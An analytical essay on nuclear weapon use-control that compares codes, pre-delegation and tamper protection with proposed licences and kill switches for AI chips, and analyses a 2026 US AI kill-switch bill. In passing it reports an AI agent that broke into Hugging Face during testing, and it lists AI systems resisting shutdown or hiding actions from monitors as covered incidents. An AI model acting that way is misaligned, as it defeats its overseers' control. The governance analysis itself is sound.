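When SAC took the unlock code out of the launch centres, it had to keep the code somewhere that would survive an attack. More people handled the codes than the Los Angeles Times suggested when it reported that only the president or his successors had the numbers. Wiese says the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, supply the codes. According to Space Daily, code controllers in a vault at each base receive new codes from Strategic Command and copy them for the people who load them into the equipment.

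*Museum Exhibit*, a display text about the airborne launch system, records that the system's planes on nuclear alert also carried the launch code for the entire Minuteman fleet. They could fire the missiles by radio if an attack killed the ground crews or cut the cables to a silo. Each extra copy of the code made an attack less likely to prevent a launch, but gave an enemy another place to steal the code.

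Sharing codes widely also makes any single betrayal worse. Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander in the Titan II missile force, gave the Soviet Union information about launch codes and attack options. Blair explains that the damage went far beyond the Titan because the whole nuclear force used the same codes. Among other things, Cooke disclosed the word that marked every order to carry out the war plan. With it, the Soviets could have recognized an attack order before American crews had finished checking that it was genuine. The military changed the word when it learned how much he had disclosed.

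An official can also lose a code. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote in his memoirs that the president's authorization codes were missing for months (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

A code that survives an attack is useless unless a survivor has the authority to use it. American presidents therefore gave commanders permission in advance to order a nuclear strike under certain conditions, a practice called *pre-delegation*. According to Blair's review, top secret documents obtained by Schlosser show that successive presidents gave this authority to senior and mid-ranking generals and admirals.

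Kennedy's advisers considered the permissions he had inherited from Eisenhower "an unauthorized launch waiting to happen" and recommended ending them. Kennedy was reluctant to overrule a famous general and did not revoke the letters that granted them, though he issued no new ones. Thomas Power, the bomber commander in charge of the strategic forces during the Cuban Missile Crisis, was sure that he could order an attack if he lost contact with the president. One of Power's own generals doubted his stability.

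The Soviet Union faced the same danger of decapitation but, in Blair's account, rejected pre-delegation as incompatible with its top-down political system. It dug deep bunkers and built Perimetr instead. People in a bunker probably still made the final decision, however. If so, the contrast with American pre-delegation is a little too sharp, and Perimetr looks like a restricted form of delegation. Equipment checked Perimetr's conditions, while an American general with a letter from the president had to judge for himself whether the letter's conditions applied.

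The two countries also apply their multi-person rules at different levels of command. Russia requires at least two of three leaders to approve nuclear use. The United States requires two officers at the console and two crews in the squadron, but only one person at the top. Blair insisted to the historian who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that a launch order does not need the secretary of defense at all, although several official descriptions of the chain of command imply otherwise. If Blair was right, the American rules guard against a crew acting without the president's order, but not against a bad decision by the president.

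### Who would sign a chip's licence

Designers of an expiring licence for AI chips must decide who holds the secret key that signs it, much the same question that SAC answered about its codes in 1977. If the chips' owner holds the key, the licence restrains a thief but not the owner, much as the Minuteman code restrained an intruder but not the crew.

The chip's maker is the most convenient signer. Nvidia already fuses cryptographic keys into its H100 at the factory, and the chip checks at startup that its firmware has a valid signature, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. But the maker earns money from customers who want their chips to run, and it has to obey the government of the country where it is based.

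In Petrie's firmware-based design, the maker could also bypass any other signer. If a regulator refused to renew a licence, whoever signs the firmware could issue a version without the licence check. The holder of the firmware key would then have final control, whatever the law said about the regulator. Petrie's later embedded off-switch prevents this by putting the authorizer's public key in permanent memory, which no update can alter. The disadvantage is that if someone steals the matching secret key, the authorizer can't replace the public key in chips already sold unless the designers have provided a spare. The military, by contrast, could change its compromised word after Cooke's betrayal.

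A national regulator would be more accountable than a company, at least to its own citizens. But other countries would have to trust it with the ability to stop their data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the main objection to remote disabling, and predicts that many states will refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

Several governments could share control of AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. The paper compares this arrangement to the two-person rule for nuclear launches, but calls the idea speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, chosen which governments would sign, or decided what should happen when one of them doesn't respond.

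The comparison with the two-person rule also makes Petrie's licences look like a stronger check than they would be. Two officers in a launch centre can see what the other is doing, and each knows enough to recognize a wrong move. A government signing a licence would see only a number from the chip, not what the chip was computing. Five signatures would show that five governments were willing to let the chip run, but not that any of them had checked the computation. To check it, they would need details of training runs that developers want to keep secret. Sastry and colleagues saw the same difficulty in their shared start switch.

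### How many must agree to run, and how many to stop

Suppose five governments each hold a key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least three have signed it (a 3-of-5 rule). Any three governments can then keep the chip running or stop it by refusing to sign, since the other two are too few to approve a licence.

Requiring more signatures to run the chip means that fewer refusals can stop it. If *k* of *n* signers must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chip. With five signers, the signatures needed to run it and the refusals needed to stop it always add up to six, so designers cannot make both running and stopping difficult.

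The same numbers determine what happens when an enemy captures signers or cuts them off. A stolen key produces a valid signature, and so does an official acting under threat. The chip checks only whether the signature is valid, just as a PAL checks only the digits. An unreachable signer has the same effect as one who refuses.

To see how the risks change, suppose each signer has a 5% chance of being unreachable when a licence is due and, separately, a 5% chance of being under an enemy's control. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation treats the signers as independent.

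| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Chance that unreachable signers stop lawful chips | Chance that captured signers can license forbidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 in 33,000 | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |

A unanimous rule is very good at preventing unauthorized use, but it would fail to renew lawful licences almost a quarter of the time and would give every government a veto over everyone's chips. A 3-of-5 rule balances the two risks. With two licences a day, it would still miss a renewal about once every 14 months, so the signers would need to renew early enough to leave time to try again.

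Governments could add a separate kill signal that requires fewer signatures. If it needed only two of the five, two governments could stop a chip immediately, even if the other three wanted it to run. This would help in an emergency, but an enemy who wanted to sabotage the chips would need to capture only two signers. A kill signal can make stopping easier than it is under the licence rule, but not harder, because three governments could still stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence.

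A chip licensing scheme has to count a signer's silence as refusal, because the licence exists to make chips stop when permission is missing. If silence counted as approval after a delay, on the model of the Minuteman timer, someone who controlled one signer and blocked messages from the other four could run forbidden chips as soon as the delay ended. The timer makes sense for a missile force because its commanders fear losing the ability to fire.

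Governments could instead appoint deputies, as American presidents did. A deputy with a copy of the key could sign if an attack or a disaster cut off the main office. But each copy is another target for theft, and a deputy might go on signing after the government had decided to stop. Preparing signed licences in advance would be safer than copying the key, since a stolen batch would eventually run out. This could work with Petrie's firmware design, but it is much less practical with the embedded off-switch, because each of its circuits requires a signature on a fresh random number.

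### Nvidia's objection

In 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected built-in shutdown controls altogether. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, without the user's knowledge and consent, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres. Nvidia holds that good security layers several safeguards so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and that a kill switch adds such a weakness.

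Nvidia's main precedent in arguing against kill switches is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It was supposed to protect people's communications while letting the government decrypt them with stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government back door undermined users' trust. Nvidia also rejects the comparison between a kill switch and the feature that lets people erase a lost phone remotely, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use that feature. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

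This criticism only partly applies to an expiring licence. The argument about hackers is strongest against a kill signal, which an attacker could forge to shut down other people's chips. A thief who stole the signing key for a licence could use it only to keep chips running that should have stopped. An attacker could still stop lawful chips, though, by blocking renewals for long enough.

Proposals for shared authority respond to the complaint about a single point of failure. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no single government or stolen key could license a chip or shut it down. Petrie's thousands of separate security circuits keep the chip from depending on any one circuit. Neither measure removes the danger of a design flaw that every chip shares, which is closer to what went wrong with the Clipper Chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges that researchers have only outlined ways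 to share the power to disable chips.

The Clipper comparison is also weaker because Clipper's stored keys would have let officials read private messages, whereas a licence key gives its holder no access to the data on a chip. Users who trust the firmware on an H100 already depend on Nvidia to guard a central signing key. The company is right that consent matters. A licence that buyers know about and load themselves is very different from a secret switch, but if they can't refuse it, someone else still controls whether their chips run. For a hospital, the simplest answer may be to leave the control out of the chips in its scanners and require it only in those for large AI data centres.

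### A shutdown law that leaves the switch with the company

A bill before the US Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would not put anything in the chip. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It may be harder to pass in the Senate. Mark (2026) reported in September, in the investment blog post *AI kill switch bill is dead*, that Senator Rand Paul had blocked fellow Republican John Kennedy's attempt to pass kill-switch legislation quickly.

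Lieu argues that the government can already force a shutdown, but only clumsily. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive, and two of Anthropic's most powerful models went offline as a result. In Lieu's view, officials had to improvise with a trade rule that left them no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps,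 such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which do not require anyone to have been hurt, include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a system pursuing goals that its developer did not intend.

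One department would make the decision. Its secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the system would stay off, as it would if a licence expired and no one renewed it. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

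But the government would hold no key, so the company would have to carry out even a valid order itself, much as a missile crew has to turn its own keys. The department could verify compliance by inspecting the company's premises and data. If the company refused, the department could fine it up to $20 million a day after a hearing, or refer the case to the attorney general for a civil lawsuit. The maximum fine is about 15 times the daily revenue that the smallest company covered by the bill gets from its system. But a company whose system brings in $7.3 billion a year would make enough from it each day to cover the fine, so the lawsuit would be the more serious threat.

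The definitions also leave a gap. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The department could argue that a model is no longer being tested once it breaks into another company's computers, but it would have more trouble arguing that OpenAI was offering an unreleased model to customers.

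## Tampering: weapons that disable themselves and chips in hostile hands

Even when everyone agrees on who holds the codes, someone without them can attack the lock, either by finding the code or by bypassing the lock, as a burglar does by taking a door off its hinges.

Weapon designers thought it was harder to stop someone from bypassing the lock than from guessing the code. They could make guessing hopeless by adding digits and limiting wrong tries, but a longer code doesn't stop a thief with the weapon on a workbench from looking for another way to complete the circuit that the PAL holds open. One designer said that bypassing a PAL ought to be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) says that designers saw bypass as the real challenge from the beginning.

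*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history of weapon safety, security and control by a retired Sandia engineer, describes an early test of whether a PAL's code could be picked. Sandia sent prototypes of its first PAL switch to the National Security Agency, whose experts tried for about two weeks and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, wasn't satisfied, and after some experiments of his own he found a way to pick the code.

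Sandia later set up teams to attack its own designs, which it called "blackhatting", and hired two outside firms to do the same. Stevens concluded from Kane's success that a good attacker may need deep knowledge of the technology more than independence from the designers. That success also shows that a failed attack proves little, even when the attackers are experts.

### From a buried switch to a protective skin

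General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the weapons laboratories in 1962 and found two of them working on different solutions. Sandia had a simple lock, intended mainly for the Jupiter missiles, that would be ready within months. Taylor reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that the lock offered no protection against tampering and would add only two to four hours to the work of an intruder who knew how to take the warhead apart.

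A few hours' delay may be enough if help is close. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, from the same period, describes a base where one American serviceman inside the fence had custody of two weapons loaded on two aircraft. Wiesner also pointed out a four-hour communication delay. If a report of a theft took that long to arrive, the thieves could have opened Sandia's lock before anyone set out to stop them.

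The Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear explosives, had started on a different approach in 1961. Its scientists wanted a system that would make the weapon useless if anyone interfered with the PAL, rather than an indestructible lock. They considered an ally seizing a weapon, a psychotic person trying to fire one, a thief stealing one intact, and a saboteur trying to detonate or ruin one. Taylor expected the system to take several years, and engineers could build it only into new weapons. It would also need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time.

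Livermore had to fight to keep the idea in a joint safety report that the three weapons laboratories drafted in 1961. Stevens was assigned to get Livermore's section on its "extreme version of PAL" removed, but Sandia gave in after Livermore threatened to withdraw its endorsement of the whole report. The published version recommended that the laboratories investigate ways to make weapons more tamper-resistant. In his memo to Kennedy in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Wiesner likewise called for research into weapons that destroy themselves when someone tries to bypass the link.

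The first PALs in service were simply attached to a weapon's electrical circuits, and their designers recognized that someone could wire around them fairly easily. The designers then buried the device deep inside the weapon, where a thief would have trouble reaching it, and disguised the switch so that nobody could tell what it did without the manual.

Stevens called the extreme detail in weapon manuals and training courses an "Achilles heel", because they described the weapons' circuits and how each component worked. He examined the manuals for two thermonuclear weapons to see how much design information they contained and how many copies the government planned to distribute.

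In more recent weapons, designers enclosed the PAL, or the entire weapon, in a protective skin. Piercing the skin damages the weapon so badly that it can't explode. According to Stein and Feaver, designers used Livermore's approach in weapons with Category D and F PALs. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables such a weapon until the weapons plant reassembles it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists this kind of "active protection system" separately from the PAL. It also lists "command disablement", which lets a weapon's guardians disable critical parts on purpose.

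Stein and Feaver date the proof that Livermore's approach worked to 1964, but Stevens's account makes that milestone look more modest. The Atomic Energy Commission had moved the work to Sandia in mid-1963, and the engineers had no performance specification to design or test against, because nobody had defined the threats or the right responses to them. Sandia finished development by 1965, shelved the technology until a customer wanted it, and disbanded the design team. With no agreed standard to test against, the 1964 demonstration probably showed only that the system could withstand the attacks its testers had thought of.

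### Could a national laboratory set off a stolen weapon?

Stein and Feaver also make the strongest public claim for these protections. They wrote that someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the technical skill of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. If so, the protection no longer depended on keeping the manuals secret.

They presented this as what people "currently believed", not as the result of a particular test. The belief deserves some weight because Sandia's teams had spent years attacking such systems. Since January 1981, the Defense and Energy departments have also had a joint agreement on how to assess the effectiveness of use control. But outsiders can't see the results. A Department of Energy order (2010) strictly limits access to any use control information that would significantly help an adversary set off a weapon or stop it from working.

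Official descriptions are also more cautious. In 1976 Admiral Miller told Congress that PALs were meant to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation. In 1996, nine years after Stein and Feaver's study, the Department of Defense still described PALs as devices that "delay" it. A modern PAL would plausibly defeat a thief who had a few days before soldiers arrived, but public evidence does not support the stronger claim that it would defeat a foreign weapons laboratory with unlimited time.

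The claim is also limited to detonating the weapon as built. A disabled weapon still contains its nuclear material, so its owners have to get the weapon back however good the lock is. A 2024 Department of Energy order therefore required measures to help recapture and recover stolen weapons, as well as measures to prevent or delay their use.

### Chips whose owner is the attacker

Most security features in today's chips protect the owner's secrets from outsiders. An expiring licence has to withstand the owner, who can keep the chip in a private laboratory and take it apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cautions that existing components were not built to withstand this. It also defines terms that help compare chips with weapons. A *tamper-resistant* device takes more resources to attack than some attackers have. A *tamper-proof* device would defeat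 every relevant attacker. A *tamper-evident* device lets an inspector see that someone has interfered with it, and a *tamper-respondent* device reacts to interference, for example by deleting its keys.

By these definitions, a weapon with a protective skin is tamper-respondent, and Stein and Feaver in effect claimed that it was also tamper-proof. Petrie proposes two chip designs and claims only that they are tamper-resistant.

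If firmware enforces the licence requirement, the chip must reject both unsigned firmware and old versions that lack the requirement. The old versions still have a genuine signature, so the chip stores the lowest version number it will accept. This number can go up but never down. Engineers call this rollback protection.

As Petrie points out, these checks can't distinguish a good release from a flawed one. If the manufacturer signs a version with a security hole and fixes it in the next, a chip that never receives the update stays vulnerable. The owners whom the licence is meant to stop have every reason not to install it.

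Firmware does little against physical attacks, but Petrie worries most about methods that would work cheaply on thousands of chips. An attack that requires expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip is a much smaller threat, because training an advanced AI model takes so many chips. A chip lock can therefore fail occasionally and still serve its purpose, whereas the designers of a PAL can't accept even one successful theft of a nuclear weapon.

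The embedded off-switch, with its thousands of separate security blocks, follows the same reasoning. Its main goal is to keep a well-funded secret project from using 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats a government that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious case. Such a government might have helped manufacture the chips or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. The design includes countermeasures, such as placing the security circuits right next to the ones they control, so that altering one risks breaking the other. Petrie also suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. Nobody has tested any of this on a real AI chip.

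### When a thousand locks are really one

The number of blocks is a poor measure of security unless the blocks fail independently. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and one working block is enough to spoil the chip's calculations, so an attacker has to defeat them all. An attacker with a 90% chance of defeating each block, independently of the rest, would defeat all 1,000 less than once in 10<sup>45</sup> attempts.

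This protection disappears quickly if the attacker learns from practice:

| Chance of defeating each block | Chance of defeating all 1,000 | Chips an attacker with 10,000 could expect to open |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 1 in 10<sup>45</sup> | None |
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | Fewer than one |
| 99.9% | 37% | About 3,700 |

The difference between 99% and 99.9% decides whether this design works, though it would hardly matter for a single lock. Defeating one block must therefore not reveal how to defeat the rest.

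A flaw that all the blocks share is worse. Suppose the design has a 1% chance of containing a hidden mistake that an attacker can find and exploit in every block at once. The attacker then has at least a 1% chance of opening the chip, whether it has ten blocks or 10,000. If the mistake exists, every chip of that model has it, so the attacker would open all of them.

Identical blocks still help against attacks that require physical work on each one. If defeating a block took an hour of skilled labour, opening 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would take ten million hours, or about 5,000 people working for a year. If the blocks share a logical flaw, the attacker avoids most of that labour because they have to discover the flaw only once.

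Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of block on each chip reduces this risk. If an attacker must defeat four designs on a chip, each with an independent 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that all four are flawed is 1 in 100 million. The real chance would be higher, because the same engineers, software tools and factory could introduce the same mistake into more than one design.

Variety also makes a chip more likely to fail for its lawful owner. If a chip uses four designs, and each has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes a block stop when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one has such a fault is 3.9%. Adding designs strengthens negative control and weakens positive control, much as adding a lock to a weapon does.

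Manufacturers could also vary the design from one chip to another, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests. A successful attack would then work on fewer chips, though each chip would be no harder to open. If the world's chips were divided equally among four unrelated designs, an attack that defeated one design would work on only a quarter of them.

### Hours with a warhead, years with a chip

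The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in NATO countries during the Cold War, and Unredacted's *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces* (2015) put the number left in Western Europe at a few hundred. Soldiers guarded the weapons, and a theft would have set off an urgent search, so the lock had to hold only until somebody recovered the weapon.

A lock that holds for a week would be very useful on a stolen warhead but nearly worthless on a smuggled AI chip. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips in use for five years, and a single data centre can hold more than 100,000. Owners have the chips from the day of delivery. Even if a government learns that some have gone missing, it may not know which country they are in.

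Having many chips also lets an attacker break some to learn how they work. A thief with one nuclear weapon has nothing left if a wrong move disables it, but someone with 10,000 chips could ruin 100 and still have 99% left. Disguised parts and secret manuals gave weapon designers some protection, but they are of little use against an attacker who can study so many samples.

The short working life of AI chips helps the defender somewhat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* puts it at around three years for an accelerator. If manufacturers fix known weaknesses in each new generation, attackers have to start again. But manufacturers can't repair mistakes in circuits they have already sold. If attackers needed a year to find a shared flaw, they would still have two years to exploit it on the chips they already owned.

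How much tamper resistance a chip needs depends on whether its owner fears being caught. If a company lets inspectors into its data centre, its chips may not need a very strong lock, because a broken seal would expose any tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes this kind of covert cheating from openly hostile settings, where the attacker doesn't care who finds out. A seal is useless on a chip that no inspector will ever see, so in hostile settings security depends on the lock alone, and the lock is least likely to hold there.

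Active protection also needs power. PALs contain a small plutonium battery that lasts for many years, but the sensors on an ordinary chip stop working when the chip is off. Designers could add batteries and keep them charged even during shipping. Another option is an enclosure that works without power. The chip derives its key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure's material, so it can't recover the key if someone has damaged the enclosure. Any enclosure must also let out the heat of a chip that draws hundreds of watts, but much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices.

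### Should a chip destroy itself?

Destroying a weapon to keep it from an enemy is a much older idea than the protective skin. In the 1960s, American troops in Europe practised blowing up their nuclear weapons with explosive charges in case an enemy was about to overrun them. Stevens watched these drills and admired the troops' efficiency, but on reflection he was astonished at how much damage they would do to the surroundings if they really destroyed so many weapons at once. A system that only disables the weapon avoids most of that damage.

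Chips could also respond to tampering in several ways. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists deleting the key a chip needs to start, blowing internal fuses, and physically breaking the silicon. None of these would endanger people nearby, but the objection is that they would often destroy the wrong chips.

Suppose each device's tamper sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average. A force of 200 nuclear weapons would have one false alarm every five years, and a weapons plant could repair the disabled weapon. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 100 a year. Losing 0.1% of its chips a year might be tolerable, but each loss could interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips as one machine.

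An enemy who can't open the lock may still be able to sabotage a chip by deliberately disturbing a sensor and triggering the self-destruct mechanism. The Department of Energy requires protection against the nuclear equivalent, the denial of authorized use, and Petrie similarly requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to stop lawful work. Triggering self-destruction could ruin the chip at once, while blocking a licence renewal takes time and does no permanent damage.

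For a weapon, the risk is worth taking because a single unauthorized explosion could kill many people. An attacker who opens a chip gains the use of only that chip, so destroying it does little good, while false alarms and sabotage mostly hurt lawful owners.

A milder response makes more sense for most chips. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip whose usage meters give different readings could discard the rest of its current licence. The security blocks in the later design could reset their allowance to zero when they detect interference. After a false alarm, a lawful owner would only have to request another licence. A smuggler who was refused one would have a chip that doesn't run, but the chip would still be intact for further tampering.

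Permanent deletion is easier to justify when it protects the owner. A company might well want its chips to erase their cryptographic keys and its AI model if a thief opened the case, since the company could restore both from copies kept elsewhere.

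## Unintended triggering: accidents, lost links and single events that trip several safeguards

A lock can also fail when nobody is attacking it. A crash, a fire or a cut cable can produce the same input as a deliberate order, and a switch will respond to it in the same way. Engineers usually guard against this by requiring several separate things to happen before a device acts, which works well unless a single event causes them all.

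### The crash at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up in the air. It was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with an explosive power of nearly four million tons of TNT. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, reproduces part of a 1987 review in which the Sandia engineer Richard Brodie traced how far one of them got towards exploding:

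1. The bomb bay twisted as the aircraft broke up, and this pulled out the bomb's arming pin. The crew would normally have pulled the pin from the cockpit with a lanyard.
2. The bomb fell out of the bay, which tugged a cable free and started the bomb's internal generator.
3. As it fell, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries came on.
4. When it hit the ground, the impact crushed a switch that sent the signal to fire.
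5. A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit, the ready-safe switch, was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not explode.

Parker Jones, a Sandia safety expert who later reviewed the accident, concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe.

In engineering, a *common cause* is a single event that defeats or triggers several safeguards assumed to be independent. The break-up of the aircraft defeated three of this bomb's safeguards, because a bomb falling out of a disintegrating bomber goes through nearly the same steps as one dropped on purpose. Suppose a designer had counted four safeguards and given each a 1% chance of failing in a crash. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 100 million. With three defeated by the break-up, it would be 1 in 100.

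The last switch was not very reliable either. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer mentions about 30 incidents in which a ready-safe switch operated by mistake. The switch needed only a 28-volt signal, which a loose wire in a damaged aircraft could supply.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, and it hit the ground at high speed. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Sandia's investigators found that the impact had turned this bomb's switch to "armed". The same impact had also broken the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to work, and without a parachute the timer had never started the high-voltage battery. (Accounts differ on whether its conventional explosive went off. Brodie wrote that it did, while the official summary records no explosion.)

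The lanyards meant to let the crew arm the bombs had pulled the pins out. Thomas Power, the head of the bomber force, had proposed getting rid of them two years earlier, for operational reasons. Stevens adds that a Sandia modification kit already on its way to the Air Force would have improved the bombs' response to such a crash. After the accident, the military withdrew this type of bomb from deployment until crews had installed the kit.

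### Strong links, weak links and the unique signal

The Goldsboro accident showed that sensors for free fall or air pressure can't distinguish an accidental drop from an intended one. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that designers needed some sign of human intent that a crash was very unlikely to produce. They also had to stop assuming that damaged electronics would fail safely, for example that a short circuit to ground would turn a bomb into a dud. Tests showed that some short circuits caused further faults and made the weapon more dangerous.

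Sandia's answer, developed between 1968 and 1972, begins by enclosing the parts a weapon needs to explode in an *exclusion region*, a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power has to get in when the weapon is meant to work, so the barrier has small gaps, and a switch called a *strong link* controls each path through them. Designers build strong links to stay open, blocking current, through a crash or a lightning strike. One typically responds to a signal from the crew and another to the weapon's flight.

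No switch survives every fire, so the weapon also contains a *weak link*, a part that it can't explode without and that fails early, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar, which melts long before the lock softens. The weapon is therefore already useless by the time the strong link becomes unreliable. Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race. The second Goldsboro bomb had similar protection by luck, because the impact that armed its switch also ruined it.

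The crew operates the strong link by sending the unique signal, a pattern of pulses that keeps lightning from arming a weapon. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes the signal as a maze with two choices at every step. The strong link receives pulses of type A or type B one at a time and compares each with a pattern cut into steel teeth. A correct pulse moves the mechanism forward one step, and a wrong one locks it.

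Spray and Cooper argue that accidents are not random, so the chance of one producing the right pattern of 24 pulses can't be assumed to be 1 in 17 million. The layout of the wires, the choice of materials and the software in the aircraft make some sequences of pulses more likely than others, and nobody can find out in advance which ones. For instance, a damaged wire might send the same pulse over and over.

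Suppose a fault repeats the previous pulse 90% of the time and switches to the other type 10% of the time. If the correct pattern were 24 identical pulses, this fault would produce it about once in 23 tries. If the pattern instead switched type 12 times and repeated 11 times, the fault would produce it about once in 6 trillion tries. A fault with the opposite bias, switching type 90% of the time, would produce the mixed pattern only about once in 700 billion tries. A well-chosen pattern is therefore harder for a biased fault to produce than for a random one. Spray and Cooper could not know how a wrecked aircraft would behave, so they tried to make pure chance the worst case.

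This protection works only if the pulses are separate events. If a computer on the aircraft stored the whole pattern, one fault could make it send all 24 pulses. Spray and Cooper therefore do not allow the equipment between the crew and the strong link to store the pattern or to pass on several pulses at once. Another Sandia study, *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, warns that such dependence between pulses can make an accidental signal more likely and that analysts often neglect it.

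### One in a million, if the links are independent

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits for new weapons. Besides the one-in-a-billion limit for normal conditions, he required that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a million per accident. Earlier requirements had also used one in a million, but did not specify whether this was per weapon, per accident or per year. If it was per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have had about a 1% chance of an accidental nuclear explosion.

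Designers meet the accident limit with two strong links, each with a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 of failing:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

One practical reason Wolfgang gives for using two modest devices instead of one excellent one is that nobody could test the excellent one enough to prove how reliable it is. By a common statistical rule, about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a device fails less than once in 1,000 tries. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tests. Such tests often destroy the part, so the factory would have to make far more parts for testing than for weapons.

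But the multiplication is only correct if one link's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose 1% of each link's failures come from something that defeats both, such as a manufacturing mistake or an unusually violent crash. Both links then fail together about once in 91,000 accidents, which is eleven times the limit. Even if better links eliminated all the separate failures, the shared causes would keep the rate at ten times the limit.

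A fuel fire is a known common cause of failure because it eventually destroys both strong links, and the weak link exists to deal with it. Sandia also tries to make the strong links respond to different kinds of input. Donnell reports that a weapon needs at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. Donnell also reports that designers should assume fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity could all strike in the worst possible order. Designers can't list every accident, so they look for features, such as a melting point, that behave predictably in any accident.

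### Old weapons on alert

The new designs did not make the thousands of weapons already in service any safer. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and was frightened. He required the new safety features in every new design and pressed for the military to modify or retire the older weapons. When he and his allies briefed Sandia's management in early 1974, they met indifference and some outright opposition. Modifying the weapons would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes and would use money that the laboratory wanted for research.

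In the mid-1970s, a formal review of the stockpile found that, for some kinds of accident, engineers could not predict what would set off any of the weapons. They also could not calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that because no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to do more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones.

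The accident record was weak support for that decision. The United States counts 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests, they could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance of about 1 in 11 that such an accident would cause a nuclear explosion. Several of the bombs had no nuclear core inside them at the time, so the evidence was weaker still.

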